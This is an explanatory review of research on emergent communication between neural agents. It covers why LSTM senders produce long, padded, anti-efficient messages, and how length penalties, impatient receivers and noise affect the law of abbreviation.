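A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer objected that the draft by Chaabouni and colleagues supported its claim about frequency only with a plot, and asked for a correlation and a hypothesis test. In their published reply, they chose a permutation test instead of a correlation, which would have required assumptions about the underlying distribution. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues had developed the test in 2013 to study human and animal communication.

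The test computes the average message length E = Σ pᵢlᵢ, where pᵢ is the frequency of input i and lᵢ the length of its message. It then randomly shuffles the lengths among the inputs and recomputes E, 100,000 times. If almost every shuffle gives a larger E than the real code, the code follows the law of abbreviation. If almost every shuffle gives a smaller E, the code is anti-efficient, because frequent inputs have longer messages than chance would give them.

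The factory code from earlier, with lengths 1, 2, 2 and 3, has an E of 1.625. There are 12 ways to assign those lengths to the four machines, and their average E is 2. Two of the 12 give 1.625 and none gives less, so a random shuffle matches the real code one time in six. Four inputs are therefore too few to rule out chance, even when the code is optimal. With 1,000 inputs, a pattern this regular would almost never arise by chance.

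For alphabets of 5, 10 and 40 symbols, fewer than one shuffle in 100,000 gave an average length as long as the learned code's. For English, Arabic and the optimal code, shuffles were just as unlikely to give an average as short as theirs. With 1,000 symbols, the test found no relation between length and frequency, because the average length is 29.98 out of a possible 30 and nearly all messages have the same length. Random typing obeyed the law with 5 and 10 symbols but not with 40. With 40 symbols, it has a 48% chance of reaching the cap without hitting the end marker, so short messages rarely run out and later inputs don't need longer ones.

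The test measures how consistently length follows frequency, but it is a poor measure of how much this adds to the average length. The average of E over all shuffles is the plain average length, with every input counted equally. In the six runs of *LazImpa*, the plain average was 29.6 symbols and the frequency-weighted average was 29.91. Giving frequent inputs longer messages therefore added about 0.3 symbols per message, while the gap to the optimal code was more than 27. With 40 symbols, the law of abbreviation is reversed, but the effect is tiny, and almost all of the waste comes from every message being long.

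The pattern is still unusual. Chaabouni and colleagues note that a large survey of human and animal communication found no system that significantly reversed the law of abbreviation, although some animal signals, such as chimpanzee gestures, do not follow it.

### Is this just what a free channel produces?

The reward structure explains why nothing pushed the agents towards short messages, but not what pushed them towards long ones. If length made no difference to training, messages should stay roughly as long as they were at the start. One reviewer nevertheless thought the result followed directly from the reward structure, according to NeurIPS's published summary of the reviews.

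Chaabouni and colleagues measured message length without training by collecting messages from 90 untrained senders. These senders chose all symbols, including the end-of-message marker, with equal probability, and their average message lengths matched those of random typing. With an alphabet of five symbols, such a sender averages about 5 symbols per message, or 7.56 if every input must get its own message. After training, the average was 26.98. Indifference to length can't account for this increase of about 20 symbols. The results for an alphabet of 1,000 symbols are much less informative, because an untrained sender already reaches the maximum length 97% of the time.

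### Long messages may be easier to tell apart

Chaabouni and colleagues attribute the long messages to the receiver's need to understand them. Zipf described two pressures on language, to be understood and to save effort, and only the first applies here because the artificial sender makes no effort. They add that people in artificial-language experiments also chose longer words when doing so took no extra effort, since long words are easier to distinguish.

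To check whether LSTM receivers have this bias before they learn anything, the researchers fed 50 untrained receivers messages from four kinds of code: messages from trained senders, random typing, the optimal code, and words from human languages. For each code, they measured the average distance between the hidden states for different messages, because more distant states should be easier for a receiver to learn to separate. The trained senders' messages produced the most distant states. Random typing came close only with 1,000 symbols, where nearly all its messages also reach the maximum length. Words from human languages separated the states poorly.

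The researchers conclude that the code suits a bias LSTM receivers have from the start. The experiment doesn't isolate length, though, because the learned messages also differ from the other codes in composition. A few symbols dominate the learned messages, and the same symbol often appears many times in a row. Length or either of these features could push the hidden states apart. A cleaner test would compare messages of the same composition at different lengths.

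The course of training separately supports the idea that long messages help the receiver learn. In *LazImpa*, Rita and colleagues plotted accuracy against average length throughout training for four runs. Early on, messages were short, and accuracy was as low as 13%, which is what a receiver scores by always naming the most frequent input. Messages then grew longer with little gain in accuracy. The agents started to communicate successfully only when messages exceeded about 25 symbols. Long messages therefore came before success, which fits this idea but would also fit any other pressure that lengthened messages early in training.

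The receiver's bias might also explain why frequent inputs get the longest messages. Over a full training run, the most frequent input appears about 170 million times and the rarest about 170,000 times. If each occurrence of an input shifts its message slightly towards a form that is easier for the receiver, the messages for frequent inputs shift many more times. This is a conjecture, and the experiments with untrained receivers do not test it.

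### Most of the length is padding

In *LazImpa*, Rita and colleagues tested which symbols the trained receiver uses. They took a message that the receiver understood, replaced one symbol with a random one, and counted the original symbol as informative if the receiver's answer changed. They repeated this for every position except the end marker.

On average, only 3.33 symbols per message, or about 11%, were informative, and all of them were near the end. About 25 of the other symbols could each be replaced, one at a time, without changing the receiver's answer. With the uninformative positions removed, the messages were shorter than the average word in the human languages and close in length to the optimal code, which has 1.96 symbols per input before the marker. They also followed the law of abbreviation. So the agents had something like an efficient code, preceded by a long stretch of padding.

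Ueda and Washio (2021), in *On the Relationship between Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise*, found a similar pattern in a game with 256 inputs. They added random noise to the receiver's memory at every step of training. The noise accumulates as the receiver reads, so it should damage the memory of early symbols most. It made little difference to message lengths, and they concluded that the end of a message is enough for the receiver even if it forgets the beginning.

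The messages also look padded. Chaabouni and colleagues found that symbols repeated far more often in the senders' messages than in 25 random codes with the same average length and symbol frequencies. The repetition increased with the length cap and has no parallel in human languages. In one run with five symbols, the messages for the third and fourth most frequent inputs start identically, with a 1, two 4s, a series of 1s and then a series of 4s, and differ only after that.

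The 11% figure is a lower limit on the share of symbols that the receiver can draw on, because replacing one symbol at a time misses information that a message repeats. Suppose a sender writes aaa for one input and bbb for another, and the receiver goes by the most frequent symbol. Replacing any single symbol leaves the answer unchanged, so the test would find no informative symbols, even though the message carries a full bit. Some of the repeated symbols could be backups of this kind.

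The test also keeps every message at its original length, so it shows that the receiver does not depend on which symbols fill the early positions, but not that it would work without those positions. When Rita and colleagues penalized these agents for length, accuracy fell, so the padding could not simply be dropped without loss. An LSTM that has always read the informative symbols after about 25 steps has not been trained to read them after two.

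The padding finding shows that agents don't need 30 symbols to hold the information, but it leaves open why the sender adds the extra ones.

### A preference hidden in the training objective

Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as Beta-VAE for Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, look for the answer in the training objective. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes inputs into a code and decodes them again, and it is trained with the penalty described earlier for straying from a prior. Ueda and Taniguchi argue that the signalling game is nearly a VAE with a prior that nobody chose.

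The usual objective is to maximise the average of

log R(x|m),

where R(x|m) is the probability that the receiver gives to the right input x after reading message m. Now let N be the number of possible messages, and add log(1/N) to this expression. N depends only on the alphabet and the cap, so the added term is a constant and training proceeds exactly as before. But the sum

log R(x|m) + log(1/N)

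is the logarithm of a joint probability, in which someone first draws a message with all N equally likely and then draws an input given that message. In this sense, the usual objective has a uniform prior over messages.

A uniform prior over messages is very far from uniform over lengths. With an alphabet of a symbols there are (a−1)^(k−1) messages of length k, so the probability of length k is proportional to

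(a−1)^(k−1), and hence to exp(k ln(a−1)).

Under the uniform prior with 40 symbols, each message length is 39 times as probable as the length one symbol shorter. About 97% of possible messages fill the cap of 30, and the average length is 29.97. Even with five symbols, three quarters of messages fill the cap and the average is 29.67. Random typing with five keys gives much shorter messages because any keystroke can end the message, so each particular long string is extremely unlikely. Under the uniform prior, a particular string of 30 symbols is exactly as likely as the end marker alone.

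Senders that matched this prior would produce very long messages, but the prior by itself does not pull them towards it, because log(1/N) is a constant and adding it to the objective leaves the gradient unchanged. The usual objective gives the same score to two codes that the receiver understands equally well, whether their messages have 3 symbols or 30.

The prior can have an effect only if something else in the objective refers to it. In a VAE, that is the penalty for the divergence between the sender's distribution over messages and the prior. For a uniform prior,

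D(S(m|x)‖uniform) = log N − H(M|X=x),

where S(m|x) is the probability that the sender chooses message m for input x, and H(M|X=x) is the entropy of that choice. Since log N is constant, penalising the divergence is the same as rewarding randomness in the sender. The length effect then follows from counting. Suppose the receiver looks only at the last three symbols before the marker. There is one way to send those three symbols with no padding, and there are 39²⁶ ways to send them with 26 symbols of padding. A sender that earns a reward for varying its messages will nearly always land on a long one.

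So the prior acts through entropy regularisation. Ueda and Taniguchi say that the regulariser used in signalling games resembles the VAE's entropy term but is not mathematically equal to it. The entropy of a whole message adds up over its symbols, so longer messages can have more of it. The usual regulariser averages over the symbols instead, which removes this direct reward for length. At each step, it pushes the choice of the next symbol towards equal probabilities. On its own, this would lead back to random typing, which gives short messages when there are five symbols.

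Ueda and Washio propose a more specific mechanism. Once a sender has learned to end a message at a certain point, the end marker has a high probability there. The entropy regulariser works against any high probability, so it makes the marker less likely at that point, and the message may run on. To test this, they halved the regulariser's weight with each position, so that it mostly affected the first few symbols and had little effect where a message would end. The standard agents again produced messages close to the cap of 30, while those trained with the decaying weight produced shorter ones. This is the most direct evidence that entropy regularisation causes part of the length, though only 7 of the 16 runs with the decaying weight succeeded, against all 16 with the standard one.

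Ueda and Washio shortened messages by combining the decaying weight with a mild penalty for messages above 30 symbols, but this did not restore the law of abbreviation. Frequent inputs still tended to have longer messages, with a rank correlation of 0.33. The uniform prior would not predict this pattern, because it is the same for every input.

Any pull that the usual training exerts towards long messages is also much weaker than the uniform prior implies. Ueda and Taniguchi show that a length penalty of α per symbol makes the implied probability of length k proportional to exp(k(ln(a−1) − α)). With a = 40 symbols, shorter messages become more probable only when α exceeds ln 39, or about 3.66. Chaabouni and colleagues used a penalty of 0.5. If the prior acted at full strength, each additional symbol would still make a length about 24 times as probable at that penalty, and messages would still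 fill the cap. Instead, the average length fell from 29.40 to 7.22.

Ueda and Taniguchi call their account an "additional interpretation", not a rebuttal of the earlier ones, and think that the prior and the networks' biases probably both contribute. The evidence fits such a combination. Entropy regularisation discourages the sender from stopping, and the receiver loses nothing by ignoring early symbols, so padding can build up. The receiver's bias could add to this, and it is the only one of the three explanations that could explain why training lengthens messages even when the alphabet is small.

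### Does it happen in other networks?

The evidence for anti-efficient codes comes mainly from LSTMs. Chaabouni and colleagues found the pattern in LSTMs of several sizes, Rita and colleagues reproduced it, and Ueda and Washio got messages near the length cap with fewer inputs. The three results are not fully independent, because the first two teams shared two members and all three used the same software toolkit.

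A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the effect was specific to LSTMs. Chaabouni and colleagues replied that they had preliminary results suggesting that a transformer receiver might be less anti-efficient, but they gave no figures, and their paper leaves transformers and convolutional networks to future work. It would make sense for transformers and LSTMs to differ on padding, because a transformer has direct access to every symbol in a message, while an LSTM has to carry early symbols forward through every later step. A full experiment with transformers would be a good test of the claim that the receiver's architecture causes the effect.

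Ueda and Taniguchi used GRUs (gated recurrent units), a simpler relative of the LSTM, on the same 1,000 inputs. Their agents tended to give frequent inputs shorter messages. But the agents trained on a different objective, with a prior that the receiver learns, so the result does not show what GRUs do under the usual objective.

Filling the available length is more widespread than the reversed law of abbreviation. *CtD* (2026) reports message lengths for recurrent senders trained with Gumbel-Softmax or quantisation, in games with four sets of images and objects. With a cap of 8 symbols, the averages were 8.00 and 7.77. Most other settings were also above 90% of the cap. The clearest exception was a game with handwritten digits, where Gumbel-Softmax agents that could use three symbols averaged about two. But the caps were far lower than 30, and the figures do not show how length varies with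 the frequency of the inputs.

Reviews of the field have tended to state this result more broadly. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) presents the absence of the law of abbreviation as a finding about neural agents in general, and attributes it to the advantage of long messages when length isn't penalized. Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, write that anti-efficiency can depend on the architecture, but they do not test this.

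One reason for the shortage of replications is that few researchers have worked with messages of variable length. Ueda and Taniguchi observe that since 2019 most studies of signalling games have used single symbols or a fixed length, so the agents could not choose how long their messages were. Recurrent networks have also remained the default. In 2025, *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* still used GRUs, in a setup it describes as about as "vanilla" as any in the literature.

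## What makes short messages for frequent inputs emerge?

In the game with 1,000 inputs and 40 symbols, agents trained without a length penalty average 29.40 symbols per message, compared with 2.29 for the optimal code. Researchers have closed most of that gap by penalizing the sender for each symbol and by making the receiver guess before the message ends. The table shows the results for this game. Lengths include the end marker, except for human words. Averages give frequent inputs more weight unless marked "plain average".

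| Training | Average length | Do frequent inputs get shorter messages? |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure on length | 29.40 | No, longer ones |
| Fixed penalty of 0.5 per symbol | 7.22 | Yes |
| Penalty that starts after success, ordinary receiver | close to 30 (plain average) | No |
| Impatient receiver, no penalty | about 20 (plain average) | Yes |
| Penalty that starts after success, impatient receiver | 3.78 | Yes |
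| Words in four human languages | 3.55 | Yes |
| Optimal code | 2.29 | Yes |

### A fixed price per symbol

Chaabouni and colleagues added a length penalty of α per symbol to the training loss. With α at 0.5, message length rose steadily as frequency fell among the 40 most frequent inputs. Messages for the other 960 were all roughly the same length, much shorter than random typing would produce. Fewer than one in 100,000 random shuffles of the messages among inputs gave an average length as short, so the code follows the law of abbreviation.

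Each symbol carries the same penalty whichever input it describes, so frequent inputs must get shorter messages because the agents incur the penalty on them more often. The most frequent input occurs 13% of the time, and cutting one symbol from its message reduces the average penalty by 0.067 per round. The same cut for the rarest input reduces it by a thousandth as much. Training therefore puts strong pressure on the agents to shorten messages for frequent inputs and almost none to shorten those for rare ones, which would also explain why message length stays flat across the rare inputs.

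With an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, a penalty of 1 brought the messages close to the optimal code. Larger penalties stopped the agents from learning to communicate. Even moderate penalties made training take longer, and fewer runs succeeded as the penalty rose.

Chaabouni and colleagues connect these failures to Zipf's competing pressures, since too strong a pressure for brevity prevents accurate communication. The difficulty seems to lie in finding an accurate code, because such a code would still have a lower total loss than sending no information. The accuracy part of the loss is in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats). The entropy of the inputs is about 5.2 nats, so communication can reduce the loss by at most this amount per round. With a penalty of 2 per symbol and a vocabulary of 1,000 symbols, a sender that emits only the end marker has a loss of about 5.2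 + 2 = 7.2. The optimal code averages 1.86 symbols, so its loss is about 2 × 1.86 = 3.7.

The agents have to learn such a code starting from random messages, though. An untrained sender with an alphabet of 40 symbols averages about 21 symbols per message, which adds more than 10 nats to the loss at a penalty of 0.5 per symbol. Perfect understanding would lower the loss by only 5.2 nats. Early in training, the quickest way to lower the loss is therefore to shorten messages before any of them has acquired a meaning. If the sender starts sending empty messages at this point, the receiver has nothing to learn from.

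*The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a length penalty in a much smaller game, in which agents communicate the numbers 1 to 5 with an alphabet of three symbols. The penalty shortened messages with little loss of accuracy. In one test, frequent numbers did not get shorter codes, but five inputs leave little room for such a pattern.

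### Charging only after the agents succeed

In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux tried to avoid this early trap by letting the agents learn to communicate first. Their sender is "lazy", meaning that it pays for length, but the price per symbol depends on how well the agents are doing:

α = accuracy^45 / 10,

where accuracy is the share of inputs that the receiver gets right, weighted by frequency. The high exponent makes the price almost zero until communication works. At 90% accuracy a symbol costs 0.0009, at 95% it costs 0.01, and at 99% it costs 0.064. It can never cost more than 0.1.

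Their receiver is "impatient". It guesses after every symbol instead of once at the end, and its loss is the average over all these guesses:

(1/n) Σ −ln R(x | first k symbols), summing over k from 1 to n,

where n is the length of the message. Only the final guess counts at test time. Suppose that a 30-symbol message carries all its information in the last four symbols. The receiver then makes 26 uninformed guesses that cost about 5.2 nats each, so the average loss is at least 4.5. If the same information came in the first four symbols, the average would be at most about 0.7. The loss therefore favours messages that carry their information at the start.

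With both changes, all six runs succeeded, and messages averaged 3.78 symbols. This is between the average lengths of human words without the closing space (3.55) and with it (about 4.55).

Rita and colleagues tested each change separately. With an impatient receiver and an ordinary sender, messages were about 20 symbols long, and frequent inputs got the shorter ones. So impatience alone is enough for the law of abbreviation, but not for short messages. With a lazy sender and an ordinary receiver, messages grew nearly to the cap of 30 symbols and stayed there, much as they do without any penalty.

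Impatience also made accuracy steadier from one training episode to the next. The mean squared deviation from the smoothed accuracy curve was about 12 times smaller than for ordinary agents. This is a practical advantage of the combined method, since the fixed penalty had made learning less reliable.

### Why the fixed penalty worked with an ordinary receiver

Chaabouni and colleagues also used an ordinary receiver, and their penalty cut the average message length by three quarters. The gated penalty in *LazImpa* failed with the same kind of receiver, and the main reason seems to be timing.

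A gated penalty starts after the agents have settled on a code. With an ordinary receiver, that code is padded, and accuracy drops when the sender shortens it. A drop from 99% to 90% makes the penalty about 73 times smaller, so the pressure to shorten nearly disappears and the agents return to their long code. Rita and colleagues attribute the failure to this.

A fixed penalty on message length applies from the first step, so the agents never settle on the long code. It also still applies when accuracy drops. Many runs fail as a result, and the published averages include only successful runs.

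Shortening messages is much safer with an impatient receiver, because the informative symbols are at the start and the receiver keeps the right answer once it has found it. The sender can therefore remove symbols from the end without changing the answer.

Timing may not be the whole explanation, because the gated penalty is also at most a fifth as large as the fixed one, and the receiver in *LazImpa* is larger. Rita and colleagues did not test a gated penalty of 0.5 or a fixed penalty of 0.1, either of which would have helped separate the effects of strength and timing.

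Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022), in *Over-communicate no more*, found something similar in a maze navigation task where the sender can give the receiver a one-symbol hint at every step. The researchers penalized each hint only after the agents had learned the task or had spent a long time trying, and then raised the penalty in stages. These agents learned as reliably as agents trained without a penalty but sent only slightly fewer hints, so the rising penalty did little to change a code that already worked.

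### Why some padding remains

The code in *LazImpa* is still 65% longer than the optimal one. When symbols are tested by replacing them one at a time, 60% are informative, compared with 11% for ordinary agents. The uninformative symbols come at the end of the message, not at the beginning as they do for ordinary agents. The sender also wastes length by using some symbols much more often than others. The receiver can name the input after 2.74 symbols on average (not counting the end marker, and weighting all inputs equally). An optimal code with an alphabet small enough to match this uneven use would need 2.50.

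Frequent inputs got shorter messages at every alphabet size tested, though the code moved further from the optimum as the alphabet shrank.

| Alphabet size | LazImpa | Optimal code | Informative symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.78 | 2.29 | 60% |
| 30 | 4.14 | 2.35 | 53% |
| 20 | 4.80 | 2.51 | 45% |
| 10 | 6.54 | 2.82 | 40% |

Rita and colleagues leave the cause of the remaining padding to future work. The form of the impatience loss may explain it. The loss is an average over the message, so once the receiver is certain of the answer, every further symbol adds a perfect guess and lowers the average. If the uncertain early guesses have a total loss of 2 nats, the average loss is 0.40 for a message of five symbols and 0.33 for a message of six. The sixth symbol lowers the impatience loss by 0.067, slightly more than the 0.064 it adds to the length penalty at 99% accuracy. A seventh would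 lower it by only 0.048. The message would therefore settle at six symbols even if the receiver were certain after three.

If this is right, impatience without a penalty rewards padding at the end, which fits the messages of about 20 symbols. This could also explain why impatience alone produces the law of abbreviation. A receiver that knows the frequencies but has not yet read anything has a loss of 2.0 nats on the most frequent input and 8.9 nats on the rarest. Rare inputs therefore have more early loss to dilute and gain more from padding. The explanation also fits the results with smaller alphabets, where the receiver needs more symbols before it is certain. Dividing the loss by a fixed number instead of the message length would test this explanation.

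Input frequency still affects message length when there is a penalty. When Rita and colleagues made all inputs equally common, messages averaged 4.27 symbols. With skewed frequencies, the unweighted average rose to 5.49, but the average weighted by frequency fell to 3.78. The penalty mainly shortens messages for frequent inputs, as it does in the experiment with the fixed penalty.

### A price on surprise

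Ueda and Taniguchi penalized message length indirectly. Their receiver guesses the input after the whole message, as usual, but it also learns to predict each symbol from the symbols before it. These predictions form a prior over messages, and the sender's loss includes the divergence between its own choices and that prior. The penalty is therefore larger for symbols to which the receiver gave a low probability.

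The weight β on this term starts far below 1 and rises towards 1 as long as the receiver's error stays low. Ueda and Taniguchi note that this schedule roughly corresponds to the gated penalty in *LazImpa*.

Ueda and Taniguchi used the same 1,000 inputs and maximum message length of 30, with alphabets of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 symbols and 32 random seeds. Messages were longer with larger alphabets, and frequent inputs tended to get shorter messages. They claim this tendency only for moderate alphabet sizes. The evidence is a plot of smoothed lengths, without a permutation test.

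It isn't obvious why this should shorten messages. Once the prior matches the sender's overall behaviour, the sender is penalised only for information, and padding carries none. If every message began with 26 copies of the same symbol, the receiver would learn to predict them and they would add nothing to the penalty.

The effect probably comes from the start of training. An untrained sender and an untrained prior both behave like random typing, which gives short messages when the alphabet has 5 symbols and long ones when it has 40. Ueda and Taniguchi use this to explain why larger alphabets lead to longer messages. The agents seem to keep some of their initial message length, so a learned prior may preserve short messages better than it creates them.

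### Do working penalties fit the implicit-prior account?

In Ueda and Taniguchi's account of the hidden prior in ordinary training, a penalty favours shorter messages only above a threshold of ln(a − 1) per symbol. The penalties that worked also provide a test of this account, and all of them, including the fixed penalty of 0.5, were far below the threshold. Neither Ueda and Taniguchi nor Chaabouni and colleagues make this comparison.

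| Alphabet size | Threshold, ln(a − 1) | Penalty that worked | Resulting average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.66 | 0.5 (fixed) | 7.22 |
| 40 | 3.66 | at most 0.1 (gated, impatient receiver) | 3.78 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 (fixed) | close to the optimal 1.86 |

The working penalties are between 7 and 37 times smaller than the threshold.

This is because the usual entropy regularisation averages over symbols. If the objective sums their entropy instead, one more random symbol from an alphabet of 40 raises the sender's objective by up to 3.66 nats, or about 3.2 after a penalty of 0.5. With the average, the extra symbol adds no entropy bonus, so the penalty lowers the objective by 0.5.

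So the threshold is correct for the objective that Ueda and Taniguchi analyse, but it doesn't apply to the training that produced the anti-efficient codes. This makes the hidden prior a weaker explanation of the length of those codes.

Ueda and Taniguchi trained agents with a fixed prior in a game with nine symbols, using a penalty of ln 9 = 2.20, just above the threshold of ln 8 = 2.08. The resulting prior is essentially random typing with nine keys. They used these agents to study how messages divide into word-like segments and did not report message lengths. A direct test would be to train agents on the summed-entropy objective with penalties above and below the threshold.

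### Earlier information in messages of fixed length

Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, used a close relative of the impatient receiver on much larger sets of inputs. The sender describes a picture, and the receiver tries to redraw it after each symbol. They call this progressive decoding. The loss is

(1/C) Σ λ^i × (error after i symbols), summing over i from 1 to C,

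where C is the fixed length of every message and λ controls how much more the later attempts count. At λ = 1, all attempts count equally. At very large λ, only the last one matters and the pressure to inform early disappears. A value of 1.5 worked best, at which the tenth attempt counts about 38 times as much as the first.

The pictures came from two artificial sets, one with 480,000 combinations of shape, colour and other features and one with 1,036,800. Since the message length was fixed, the researchers measured the "useful length", the number of symbols after which the drawing is good enough. It fell from 10.0 to 7.5 symbols on the smaller set and from 9.3 to 6.6 on the larger one.

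The result on the larger set is more convincing because the final error did not change, so the receiver reached the same quality sooner. On the smaller set, the final error rose from 0.212 to 0.238. Both errors are above 0.2, the threshold for a good enough drawing, and a message that never reaches this threshold is counted as using all its symbols. The baseline of 10.0 may therefore partly reflect drawings that never became good enough.

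Like impatience, progressive decoding moves information towards the start of a message. It does not shorten the message, because the sender must always fill all C positions. The experiment also cannot show the law of abbreviation, which requires messages of different lengths and inputs of different frequencies. Here, it mainly provides evidence that early guessing still works when there are hundreds of thousands of possible inputs.

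*Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) adapts the impatient receiver to study why speakers keep grammatically related words close together.

### Paying with time

A length penalty is an artificial term that the designer adds to the loss. In the maze experiment, Kalinowska and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that arises from the task itself. The receiver must reach a target, which in the main maze takes nine moves and two turns at junctions. The sender sees the whole maze but cannot move. At each step it can send one of four symbols or a null symbol that means silence.

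The researchers compared hints without a penalty to hints with two kinds of penalty. Under a fixed penalty, the sender lost 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 for every hint, against a reward of 1 for reaching the target. Few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably. Senders stopped sending hints at the beginning of training, before the hints meant anything, as expected from the arithmetic for the signalling game.

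Under the time cost, the receiver got a hint only if it stood still for one step to ask. The agents solved the maze as reliably as agents with free hints and sent the fewest messages. A receiver that could see the three cells in front of it asked about 2.06 times per episode, against an optimum without memory of 2, one for each junction. A receiver that could see nothing asked about 9.76 times, against an optimum of 9.

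The agents' reward shrinks by 1% for every step, so a question reduces it by about 0.01, the same as the smallest penalty. But the sender isn't penalized for its hints, so it has no reason to stop trying them out early in training. The receiver decides when to ask, and only has to learn when a hint is worth a step. Since the experiment changed both the kind of penalty and the agent that bears it, it doesn't show which of the two matters more.

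In some mazes, receivers that lost time by asking for hints took slightly longer routes than the others. Receivers with a memory kept asking at each junction, although they could have asked once and remembered the answer. All the hints were one symbol long, so the experiment tests how often agents communicate, not whether frequent inputs get shorter messages.

### Which conditions are necessary, and which are enough?

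By definition, the law of abbreviation requires that some inputs be more common than others and that the sender be able to vary the length of its messages. These conditions are not enough to produce the law, since the agents with anti-efficient codes met both.

Short messages seem to need a penalty that grows with length, since no agents in these experiments came near the optimal code without one. Frequent inputs can get shorter messages than rare ones without a penalty, as happened with the impatient receiver. Shortening messages overall does not guarantee this pattern, since frequent inputs still tended to get the longer messages in Ueda and Washio's shortened codes.

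Two setups have so far been enough to produce both short messages and the law of abbreviation. The first is a moderate length penalty applied from the start, which works in the runs that learn to communicate. The second, which is more reliable, combines an impatient receiver with a penalty that begins after communication succeeds. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* credits the length penalty alone in its summary table, though its text also names impatience. The ablations in *LazImpa* show that only some length penalties are enough on their own.

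The main gaps are in the kinds of agents tested. The experiments that measured the law of abbreviation used one recurrent sender, one recurrent receiver and at most 1,000 inputs. Short messages might emerge with less impatience if the receiver were a transformer, which has direct access to every symbol. The closest evidence comes from models that already know a human language. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) found that language models trained only to succeed kept repeating full messages, while models also penalized for message cost shortened them as a game went on. Populations of agents raise a further problem, because several receivers must learn to understand a sender's shorter messages.

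## When is a longer message the better one?

The optimal code is optimal only if the channel delivers every symbol unchanged and the receiver faces the same kind of choices after training as during it. The experiments on short messages met both conditions. When either condition is not met, a code without spare symbols tends to fail, so a code's efficiency depends on the noise and the range of cases it was trained for.

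### What one wrong symbol costs

*Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues, 2021) describes a language for four objects that uses only the symbols a and b. A red square is aa, a red circle ba, a green square ab and a green circle bb, so the first symbol gives the shape and the second the colour. The paper's noisy channel changes each symbol into a different one with a fixed probability.

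The four messages use all four two-symbol strings, so every error produces another valid message. If ba turns into bb, the receiver picks the green circle and cannot detect the error. If each symbol has a 10% chance of error, both arrive intact 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and the receiver picks the wrong object in the other 19% of rounds.

The table shows the effect of repeating each symbol. The last column is for a less damaging channel, which replaces 10% of symbols with a visible blank. The receiver there guesses only if every copy is blank.

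| Message for the red circle | Symbols | Right object | Wrong object, no sign of error | Right object with blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ba | 2 | 81% | 19% | 90% |
| bbaa | 4 | 81% | 1.6% | 99% |
| bbbaaa | 6 | 94% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Doubling every symbol does not make the receiver right more often, because it has to guess at random when the two copies disagree. But the receiver can now detect the error, which helps if it can ask again. A third copy lets the majority decide. If symbols are blanked instead of changed, a second copy is already enough for 99%.

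Shannon showed that a noisy channel has a capacity, the largest number of bits per symbol that a code can send with an arbitrarily low error rate. For a channel that flips each of two symbols with probability ε, the capacity is 1 − h(ε), the same expression as the rate-distortion function of a fair coin. When ε is 10%, the capacity is 0.53 bits, so reliably naming one of four equally likely objects takes at least 3.8 symbols on average, compared with 2 without noise. If 10% of symbols are blanked out instead of flipped, it takes at least 2.2. Codes approach these limits only by encoding many objects together.

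The optimal code for 1,000 inputs and 40 symbols would have the same problem. At a 10% error rate, about 87% of its messages would arrive intact if the end marker always survived. A damaged marker would be worse, because the receiver would not know where the message ends.

Extra symbols protect a message from channel errors only if they carry information that other symbols also carry. Agents trained without a length penalty sent nearly 30 symbols per message, but only about 3.3 of them were informative by the test in *LazImpa*. If the channel changed 10% of symbols, it would change at least one of the informative ones in roughly 30% of messages.

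### Noise in the sender, the receiver or the channel

Ueda and Washio asked whether noise alone could produce the law of abbreviation. Their idea came from psychology. People seem to hold the words they are about to say in a short-term store that decays, which would make long words harder to produce.

They used their game with 256 inputs and 40 symbols, including the adjusted entropy regularisation and the mild penalty on messages above 30 symbols. During training only, they added noise to the sender, the receiver or the channel, one at a time. For the sender and the receiver, they added random numbers to the LSTM's memory at every step, with a standard deviation of 1/4, 1/2 or 1. For the channel, they replaced each symbol with a random other one with a probability of 1%, 5% or 10%. They exempted the end marker because inserting or deleting it would have had too strong an effect.

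The table gives the rank correlation between an input's frequency and the length of its message. A positive number means frequent inputs tend to have longer messages, and the law of abbreviation requires a negative one.

| Place of the noise | Correlation, from weakest to strongest noise | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 11 of 16 |
| Sender | 0.11, 0.11, 0.01 | 7 of 16, 8 of 16, 6 of 32 |
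| Receiver | 0.27, 0.28, 0.27 | 7 of 16, 4 of 32, 5 of 16 |
| Channel | 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 | 9 of 16, 6 of 32, 7 of 32 |

Only noise in the sender made a large difference. The strongest noise removed the reversed pattern but did not produce the law of abbreviation. Ueda and Washio think that noise builds up in the sender's memory as it writes, so the sender loses track of the input during a long message. The informative symbols also moved towards the start of the message, as this explanation predicts. However, fewer than one in five runs succeeded at the strongest setting, and the correlations cover only successful runs.

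Noise in the channel changed message lengths little, but it made the receiver's answer less likely to change when a single symbol was replaced at the start, middle or end of a message. The agents had apparently built redundancy into messages that were already long. Ueda and Washio tested the finished codes on a clean channel, so they did not measure how well the redundancy protected against noise.

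### Spare symbols or better structure

In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025), messages had a fixed length. The sender described a photograph in ten symbols from an alphabet of 20, and the channel replaced some of the ten with blanks. The receiver had to find the photograph among 1,024 candidates, or 4,096 in a harder test.

| Training | 1,024 candidates, clean | 1,024, half blank | 4,096, clean | 4,096, half blank |
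|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean channel | 99% | 11% | 97% | 6% |
| Half the symbols blank | 99% | 82% | 97% | 68% |

Training with noise did not hurt performance on the clean channel, probably because the messages had spare capacity. Ten symbols from an alphabet of 20 can carry 43 bits, and picking one of 4,096 candidates takes 12. Agents trained with 25% or 75% blanks were about as robust as those trained with 50%.

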